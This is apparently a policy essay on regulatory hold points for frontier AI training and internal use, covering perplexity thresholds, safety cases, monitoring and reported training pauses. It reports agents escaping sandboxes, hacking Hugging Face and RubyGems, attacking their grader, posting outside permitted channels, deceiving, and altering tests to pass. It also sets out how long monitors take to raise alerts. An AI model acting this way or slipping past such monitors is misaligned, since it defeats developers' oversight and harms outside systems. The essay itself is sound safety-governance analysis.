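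Compute thresholds also don't account for gains in efficiency. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years, and its developer would no longer need consent. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who wrote in a personal capacity that efficiency gains appear to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

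Capability tests measure the danger more directly. A hold point might apply to any model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for frontier developers, describes four ways to use such tests. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, or submit to a single auditor and all pause if any one model fails. In the fourth version, the law requires them to run the tests and to pause if they discover dangerous capabilities. Competition law is a serious obstacle because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. A legal duty to pause would probably ease that problem, since companies would no longer be acting on an agreement with their rivals.

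Tests need a model to test, so a regulator can use them to halt a training run partway through but not to decide whether to let it begin. They also cover only the abilities that somebody thought to look for, and they go out of date. Pachocki writes that models had largely mastered the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period by the time of GPT-4.

Planned use is the trigger most like ONR's. A developer would need consent if it planned a specified activity, such as connecting a model to the internet, letting it direct AI research or publishing its weights. This avoids having to measure intelligence. The European Union's AI Act already works partly this way, requiring checks before certain high-risk uses. But the rule would depend on developers describing their plans honestly, and general-purpose models end up with uses that nobody planned. It would also apply to harmless cases, such as a student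 publishing the weights of a tiny model, unless the law combined it with some measure of capability.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another trigger, based on how well a model predicts text. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that did come next.

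If a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that, used because there are three tokens, is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. If it had given each token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would have been 2. A model that gave every token in the passage a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

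Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which is also the error that pre-training reduces. OpenAI published approximate values for its own models on 22 November. The right-hand column below converts them to ordinary perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is normal.

| Model or level | What Pachocki associates with it | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
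| GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A recent internal upgrade | Solutions to open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Next window | Further abilities, as yet unknown | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Perplexity hardly changes while abilities change enormously. Pachocki favours the measure because it has remained a useful guide while individual tests came and went. He also expects AI to speed up pre-training research, perhaps with an "avalanche" of advances as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring can keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay below it until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the systems that now read a model's written reasoning for signs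 of bad behaviour. He expects current methods of checking alignment to deteriorate further, and models to get better at noticing that they are being tested.

Perplexity has a practical advantage over capability tests. A developer can track it throughout a training run and often predict it from smaller runs. A regulator could therefore set a perplexity level at which training must stop until the regulator consents.

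Comparison between laboratories is much harder, as Pachocki admits. Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, and a company that trained on more code of that type might score better without having a more capable model. The average error also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. A total error of 100 on a passage averages 1.0 over 100 tokens, but 1.25 if another company's software divides the same passage into 80. Mint's *Explained* limits fair comparison to models that share both a test text and a way of dividing it. Averaging over characters would remove the effect of token size but not the difference in test texts.

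InfoCom, again citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify the published figures. However, at least one comparison across companies exists. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* reports that Microsoft AI measured its base model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparison is evidently possible when a company shares its test. A regulator would want to hold the test text and keep it secret, because a developer could improve its score by training on the answers.

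Pachocki lists three further weaknesses. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, so no one can infer from a score alone what a model might do. It also has an unknown floor, because some text is unpredictable even in principle. Near that floor, a smaller fall in perplexity would mean a larger gain in ability, so evenly spaced thresholds would become steadily more permissive.

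The most damaging weakness of perplexity as a trigger is that it doesn't reflect improvements made after pre-training, including step-by-step reasoning. thezvi observes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A rule based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. It would have detected the recent surge in pre-training, although the philosopher Toby Ord has raised a concern, which thezvi doubts, that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement.

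The triggers therefore suit different stages. Before a scale-up, the regulator has almost nothing to go on except compute and a forecast of perplexity. For internal use and expanded access, a suitable trigger is what the developer plans to do with the model, because the developer knows when it is about to connect a tool or remove a safeguard. Capability tests suit external release, when there is a finished model to examine. A low compute threshold could exempt small models from all these hold points, provided the regulator lowered it as methods improved.

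### Staged proposals, from Avin to OpenAI

Avin's flow chart shows a possible full sequence, which would apply to fewer than 1 per cent of developers. Before training begins, the supplier of computing power would check whether the customer is under sanctions, and the developer would classify the planned model by its expected risk. Training a very high-risk model would be a serious crime. For a high-risk model, the developer would have to "seek permission", either through a licence from a national regulator or through a recognised peer-review process.

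The developer then trains the smallest version that works and submits it to an outside evaluator. If the model behaves in unexpected and risky ways, the developer stops development, reports the problem and pays for research into it. Otherwise, the developer trains larger versions step by step, sending each intermediate version, or checkpoint, for evaluation. An outside auditor examines the plan for specialised training. Before release, experts look for harmful behaviour, members of the public give their views, and somebody must judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Release is gradual. After some years of exclusive use by the developer, the model either becomes open source or passes to a public body, depending on another audit.

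Small steps are sensible when there is no predictive theory, but they work only if there is some warning of trouble. Avin's list of unaddressed problems includes a model that begins to deceive its developers between steps, without any earlier sign. The chart also has no separate stage for the developer's own use of a model, an omission that was easy to make in 2024.

Checkpoints returned in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. The evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. They would examine training processes as well as finished models, so they could check a model between stages of its training and before its release. Companies in democratic countries would then agree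 on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei opposed a general halt. He argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also presents Amodei as advocating voluntary standards while legislation catches up. By November he was outlining that legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which names five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

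Pacing and hold points overlap but are not the same. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI models above a specified level of capability are developed. A rule could do that by setting dates alone. For instance, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. A fixed delay like this is a waiting period unless starting the work also depends on evidence. Amodei's September plan is closer to a hold point because it includes outside confirmation.

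OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's proposal. It proposes two principles. The first is that progress beyond each of a series of capability thresholds should require proof of sufficient safeguards. The second is that there should be limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, which society could raise as safety methods and human abilities improved. These limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned model, on the grounds that people may be unable to control something they cannot understand.

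The thresholds OpenAI proposes are effectively hold points, though it doesn't call them that. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards before building more powerful systems, which places the hold at scale-up. OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the trigger. The evidence at the first threshold would concern monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI wants common rules because its own September pause set it back against competitors, who might not have been taking the same precautions.

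The proposal does not specify a perplexity score for the first threshold, a standard for adequate monitoring, or who would enforce either. Altman called it "a high-level idea" in a post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, and said the details would matter a lot. Until developers or governments settle those details, each company can still decide for itself whether it has reached the threshold and whether its monitoring is good enough to cross it.

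## What would a developer have to show before scaling up training?

A regulator has no finished model to examine before a scale-up. Before pre-training, the developer has only a plan, some smaller models and the computers for the run. Before a large reinforcement learning run, it has a base model that does not yet have the abilities it hopes to add. The developer therefore has to show that it can carry out the run safely, even if the model turns out more capable or worse behaved than it expects.

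The evidence a developer would have to show depends on the kind of training. During pre-training a model only predicts text and takes no actions, so the main dangers are that somebody steals the weights or that the developer ends up with a model it isn't ready to handle. An application to start pre-training should therefore focus mainly on forecasts and security. In reinforcement learning, many copies of the model attempt tasks, often with tools, and one of them may reach outside systems, so containment and monitoring matter more.

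### Evidence that can exist before the run

To forecast a large model's error, the developer first trains a series of smaller models by the same method, each with ten times the computing power of the last, and measures each one's average error at predicting text. Suppose the errors are 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82 (invented figures). The first tenfold increase removed 0.10 and the second removed 0.08, which is 80 per cent as much. If that pattern continues, another tenfold increase will remove 0.064, and the large model's error will be about 0.756. These figures follow the formula 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^k, where k is the number of tenfold increases and 0.5 is the limit below which the error would not fall, however much computing power was used.

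Such a forecast holds only while the training method stays the same, so adding a new algorithm after the trial runs invalidates it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before adding them to training. A regulator could go further and require new trial runs.

Prediction error is also a poor guide to what a model will be able to do, as OpenAI concedes about perplexity, a measure of that error. The developer can extrapolate scores on capability tests too, but if all the small models score zero on a task, there is no trend to extend. A sensible developer would forecast a range of capabilities and build safeguards for the top of that range.

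Inspectors can check security before training starts, and Anthropic's recent work suggests what they might examine. Mathur reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure does not measure how many issues remain. An inspector would learn more from how quickly new flaws are still being found and from an independent team's attempt to steal the weights. Amodei called the number representative of the industry, so a developer that has not searched as hard probably has thousands of similar flaws.

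OpenAI's account of managing risk from training to deployment describes the several barriers it now uses for containment. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models then try to get out. OpenAI reports that they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. These attacks are good evidence of how well the barriers contain today's models, but scaling up is meant to produce a stronger one, so the developer would have to repeat the attacks during the run with the model it was training.

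Monitoring is meant to catch what the barriers miss. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI expanded in August. Classifiers, programs that sort activity into categories, inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent might therefore have about an hour before anyone stopped it, which is a long time for software that acts much faster than people do.

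OpenAI wants its monitors to have high recall, meaning that they miss few real problems, but such monitors can raise many false alarms. Suppose a run produces a million sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags one in a thousand harmless sessions. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, or 42 an hour, along with nine real ones a day. The application should therefore state who will handle alerts overnight, as well as how many planted violations the monitor caught in trials. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers, so a developer short of computing power has a reason to cover less.

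The developer can also commit to checks part-way through the run. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies' policies, found that developers typically planned evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Before the run began, a regulator would want the developer to state in writing when each check would happen, which tests it would use and which results would end the run.

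Unfinished models are hard to test. Part-way through pre-training, a model continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the developer has to give a copy some post-training before tests can measure much. A low score may then reflect hurried post-training instead of a lack of ability. Evaluators have to make a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do, and a regulator should ask how much time and computing power they will have.

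### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 are the most detailed published account of what a developer should show before a training run. They apply to starting or continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. They do not cover pre-training, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they do not cover internal or external deployment either.

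OpenAI divides the guidelines into technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment. The technical safeguards start with the training tasks. Training rewards whatever scores well, so a flawed task can teach a model to cheat, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded when a program passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests. OpenAI wants people and AI agents to look for such flaws, and graders (the programs or models that score each attempt) to penalise cheating.

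Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, and should set thresholds at which this blocks the run. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could reward reasoning that looks innocent, and the monitors that read it would become much less useful. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists further measures, including analysis of earlier runs and worst-case stress tests.

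To test containment, OpenAI recommends doing a safety analysis and then repeatedly using partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service the model could access. The developer should keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the system should pause the run automatically. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a developer should be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's outputs, for instance to generate training data or to grade another model. Otherwise, a fault could pass into later models even after the developer shut down the original.

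According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member writes a dissent report on any holes in the safety case, with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for training answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Auditors should have enough access to check its contents, and the company must be ready to pause every affected run if anyone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

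After a serious incident, researchers should repeat parts of the training with selected elements removed to find out what caused the behaviour. OpenAI also says developers should publish the findings and tell affected third parties promptly.

These are sensible requirements, and a regulator could adopt many of them as they stand. But everyone with a veto works for the developer, and a research head who can block a run probably also wants the model it would produce. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff. He would count an attempted breach as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it, which seems right because the attempt itself is evidence of how the model behaves. He worries more that a list of known risks leaves out the ones nobody thought of. He considers the guidelines a good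 list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

Since November, outsiders have examined some of the evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their first assessments cover models during training and internal use. Apollo is placing a team of six at OpenAI for four months to test several claims, including that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developer's intentions. The team can examine checkpoints, training data and records of interventions. OpenAI may redact confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. thezvi argues that this falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators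 the same access as employees. The evaluators also only report their findings under these agreements, and do not give or withhold consent.

Amodei's proposed legislation would come closer to a consent requirement. According to Mathur, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model, and regulators could block training if they found the risk unacceptable. This would require consent only if developers had to wait for the regulator's decision before they began training. If they could begin during the review, the regulator would have only a power of direction.

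### The critique from safety engineering

Some safety engineers think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the method behind it. Feakins and colleagues made this argument six months before OpenAI published its guidelines. In most of the proposals they review, the developer builds a model, tests it and then argues that it is safe to deploy because the tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development. The engineers do test for bird strikes, but a test flight without a crash would not be enough to show that the aircraft is safe.

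The original idea is not limited to finished models. Buhl and colleagues defined development to include design, training, fine-tuning and the application of safeguards. But later work concentrated on deployment, and one earlier framework that Feakins and colleagues discuss left decisions about whether to continue training as a possible extension.

A hold point at scale-up would correct part of this by making the developer write its argument before training. It could also create a new problem, because choices at one stage create hazards at another. Feakins and colleagues object for this reason to a separate "pretraining safety case", which other researchers had suggested. Their example is knowledge useful for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model acquires this knowledge from its pre-training data, which are too vast for the developer to remove every relevant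 passage. Training on human feedback then makes the model less likely to share it, but imperfectly, so the developer adds further safeguards. A safety case that covered only reinforcement learning would take the pre-training data as given, even though the developer had its best chance to reduce the hazard there.

One possible way around this is to follow British nuclear practice, in which a single safety case develops along with the reactor. An AI developer could submit a first version of its safety case before pre-training, then add the pre-training results and revise the argument before reinforcement learning. Each consent would cover the next stage, but reviewers would always see the whole case.

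Feakins and colleagues also propose that developers begin with hazards instead of test results. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and its risk combines the probability and severity of that harm. The developer first tries to eliminate each hazard. If it cannot, it reduces the probability or severity, records what it has done in a hazard log and names the person who accepts the remaining risk. The safety case then explains why the evidence supports each claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for relying on test results alone to support the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The template lacks an argument that those tests would have revealed the relevant ability if the model had it.

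One example of a safety case for AI uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. In 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this form. The main claim in the AI example is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The diagram then covers two hazardous events, which are help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For each event, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

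Feakins and colleagues also want evidence about the company itself. They suggest that arguments about an organisation's culture matter more for very capable models, because nobody can see clearly inside such a model and a careless company would be less likely to notice trouble. Earlier researchers had implied that these arguments matter mainly for weak models. Feakins and colleagues are right, especially about scale-up, because the company can be assessed before the model exists.

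Their proposal has gaps. Its evidence comes from published research, and nobody has yet used it to support a real decision about a frontier model. They accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for systems this unpredictable. They also note that the harm from an existential catastrophe appears infinite, and they suggest that the ALARP principle eases this difficulty. It does so only if somebody first puts a finite value on the harm. Otherwise no cost is grossly disproportionate to even a tiny reduction in the risk, so ALARP, read literally, would never allow training to begin. A regulator would have to decide what probability of catastrophe is tolerable, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one.

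In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that the established methods work for advanced AI at all. Long is a doctoral student among the safety engineers at the University of York, where Feakins and Habli also work. An engineer usually starts by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, then argues that the system is safe under stated conditions. Training and testing make both steps harder, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A safety argument that assumes a boundary is of little use if the model can cross it, so the developer needs evidence that the boundary holds.

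An older objection is that safety cases encourage a developer to collect reasons for a conclusion it has already reached. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety" and think that gathering evidence about risks throughout development would prevent it. OpenAI's dissent report may also help, but only if the person who writes it doesn't depend on the training team for promotion.

### Training that developers have already stopped

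In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that let them run code or reach the internet. It later restored a more limited way of running code and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. On 19 August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI still had to move a significant number of jobs to more secure systems.

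OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Altman told Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down*, that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment". It used smaller training runs to assess the model's behaviour and check the safeguards, much as a regulator would have asked it to. But OpenAI published no pass mark, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the results had met a standard or the company had just become confident enough to proceed.

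Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning over the same summer, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). After disclosing three incidents in July in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions, it suspended its higher-risk training environments for pre-release models for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by 1 September, and Anthropic decided on both the pause and the restart.

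Less than a month after restarting its largest run in August, OpenAI paused a second time, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. It did so because an agent had reached a public chatbot through a gap in the company's internet restrictions. The incident is a reason to doubt the judgement behind the restart, although outside inspectors might have missed the same gap.

This pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning without internet access. OpenAI has since said that frontier training should have no live internet access, given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security. The absence of internet access is the easiest of the conditions attached to these restarts for an outsider to check, because inspectors can look for a connection and try to break through the barriers. But OpenAI published its detailed account of the containment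 tests on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. It was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI hopes to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model. Under a system of hold points, OpenAI would have to explain in its application for that run what had caused the deception and what it had changed.

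Anthropic's delay of pre-training is different because it began without an emergency. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It is also improving its pre-training data and reinforcement learning environments.

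Anthropic's announced pause in pretraining has some features of a hold point. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The words "at least" allow for a longer delay. But the quoted passage names January as the start of training and does not define the standard. If the security work is unfinished in January, Anthropic will have to choose between keeping its schedule and meeting a standard that only it can interpret.

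In each of these cases, evidence probably influenced the restart or planned start, but the developer's own judgement was decisive. The developers could, with little effort, have made their decisions easier to check by publishing in advance which results would keep training stopped.

### An illustrative consent request

The following request and its figures are hypothetical. A developer wants to pre-train a model with ten times the computing power of its largest trial run. It has already trained the three smaller models in the forecasting example above, using 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent of the planned computing power.

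| Subject | What the developer claims | Evidence it submits | What stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The finished model's error will be between 0.74 and 0.77 | Results of three trial runs, with capability tests on each model | Error below the range forecast for a checkpoint, or a change of training method |
| Security | A well-funded thief could not copy the weights | Report of a four-week attack by an outside team, with a list of unfixed flaws | A new flaw that exposes the weights |
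| Containment | No test of a checkpoint can reach the internet | Escape attempts by the developer's strongest existing model | Any contact with an outside network |
| Monitoring | Monitors catch at least 95 of 100 planted violations | Trial results, false-alarm rate and staff rota | A priority alert that nobody answers within 15 minutes |
| Checks | Evaluators will test the model at 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the run | The tests, the evaluators' names and the time they will have | A result above the level for which the developer designed its safeguards |

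The developer attaches its hazard log, a dissent report with the training team's reply, and a list of work still to do. It also names the executive who accepts the remaining risk. The regulator's consent covers pre-training and the tests at each checkpoint. Before starting reinforcement learning, the developer must submit a revised safety case that includes the results so far.

The developer would stop the run if the error fell further than the forecast allowed, even though it wants a low error. The model would be learning faster than expected, and may be acquiring abilities nobody has prepared for. The developer would then save the checkpoint, test it and ask the regulator for permission to continue.

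Inspectors could verify the security and containment claims by having their own team attack the systems. They would have to take the forecast partly on trust, so the first check comes at 10 per cent of the training run. By then the run has used as much computing power as the largest trial, so the partly trained model and the trial model should perform similarly. If they don't, the regulator learns that the forecast is unreliable while 90 per cent of the training remains.

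## What would it have to show before using a new model internally?

Before any customer sees a new model, evaluators give it tools and set it tasks, engineers use it to write the company's software, and researchers use it to help build the next model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI admitting in August 2026 that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. A hold point for internal use would have to cover all of this work, so the developer would have to seek the first consent before it had any record of the model using real tools.

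### How an unreleased model can do harm

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models, began as a test of hacking ability. According to Common Dreams' *Hit the Brakes*, several hundred agents escaped in July 2026 from the systems where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's. They attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. No customer was involved. In September Amodei warned that a more capable group of agents could have built a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that controlled much of the internet.

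Months earlier, OpenAI's agents had hacked into RubyGems, an online service for programmers, also during testing. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to Anthropic from the aggregator Freedom Bunker, reports that in late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs. It attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

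A model can also do harm through the code it writes. Anthropic said in June that Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its systems. If some of that code isolates other models or records what they do, a flaw in it, accidental or deliberate, could weaken the safeguards on every later model. Human reviewers are one defence, but they have much more code to read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

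The developer would also have to address the model's part in training its successor. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed, and in April 2026 the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* points out that these figures are self-reported and unaudited. The task is narrow, but it bears directly on how quickly the next model arrives. AI Futures Project expects AI models to eventually be able to sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves instead of to the developer.

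### A hold point before testing

Because tests can cause harm, the developer would need one consent to test the model with tools and another to use it afterward. When the developer applies for the first, nobody has yet observed how the model behaves with real tools, so the evidence has to be about the barriers around the test and the people and programs monitoring it.

OpenAI has changed its practice in this direction. It says the incident showed that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Staff must also pause an activity unless they can quickly dismiss a serious alert. This rule applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI extended the rule to all use of Astra with tools after determining on 7 August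 that the model might have critical hacking abilities. A regulator could copy that arrangement, with stricter conditions for testing whenever early results suggest that a model is more dangerous than expected.

Delaying tests also harms safety, because developers find out that a model is dangerous by testing it. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved its research to more secure systems in August. A regulator could similarly handle requests to run safety tests before other requests.

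Passing the tests would still not justify giving the model to the whole staff. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a model for long-running tasks from its staff before the Hugging Face incident. Previous models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside it. In one instance it posted on public pages of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, although its instructions allowed it to communicate only through Slack, an office messaging service. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that incidents of this kind led to the suspension.

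The earlier tests probably missed this behaviour because it appeared only over long tasks. OpenAI discovered it while few employees were using the model, so withdrawing the model was fairly easy. If every engineering team had depended on the model by then, the company would have had a much stronger reason to leave it running during the investigation.

### Four steps to full internal use

Internal use could proceed in steps, as reactor commissioning does, with each step producing evidence for the next. The table gives one possible sequence with hypothetical numbers. A regulator would have to set the actual numbers according to the model's abilities.

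| Step | What the developer measures | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed tests | Attempts to exceed permissions, how often the model recognises a test, and how many planted violations the monitors catch | Any contact with a real outside system, or a failure to show that attempts occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs |
| Limited staff | The same attempts during real work by 50 employees over four weeks | A rate clearly above the sandbox rate, or one serious attempt that the monitors missed |
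| Wider staff | Security flaws in the model's code, the share of planted flaws that reviewers catch, and the time needed to withdraw the model | Reviewers missing more than 1 planted flaw in 20, or a withdrawal drill that takes over an hour |
| AI research | How much the model speeds up research, and whether people can explain its changes to training and monitoring code | A speed-up above the level agreed in advance, or an important change that nobody can explain |

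A developer needs to run many sandboxed tests. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 is about 8 per cent. Even if all 122 runs had had no unsanctioned actions, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.4 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To show at that level that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without a single incident. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, and both assumptions may be false.

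A rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high for wide use. If employees gave the model 10,000 tasks a day, it would try to exceed its permissions about ten times a day. The sandbox result therefore justifies only a small trial, to find out whether the rate holds in real work. If 50 employees each set 20 tasks a day, the trial would cover 20,000 tasks in 20 working days, and the developer would expect about 20 attempts at the sandbox rate. A count of 100 would mean that the sandbox tests had been misleading and that the developer should return to them.

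OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and controls in the surrounding system as the model gains access. A model that assists engineers needs access to the company's real code to be useful, so strong sandboxing alone cannot justify making it available to more staff. The case for doing so has to rely more on evidence about the model's behaviour, which is weaker than evidence about its containment.

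Outsiders have some experience of inspecting internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot focused on rogue deployment, in which agents run outside their developer's control. It suggests that competing developers can accept the same inspector, although these companies were not applying for permission.

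Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The word "full" suggests that some employees could still use it. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* treats the delay as a sign that the company now applies safety controls to models it does not intend to release publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic thus already distinguish limited from wide internal use, so a hold point between those stages would fit their existing practice.

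### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The last step, AI research, adds the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then do the same. If this happens fast enough, people may have little time to study one model before it has helped build the next. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model to be used for AI research would therefore want to know how much it speeds up the work.

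The best outside evidence comes from METR, which takes no payment from the companies it assesses. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

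The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025, and estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

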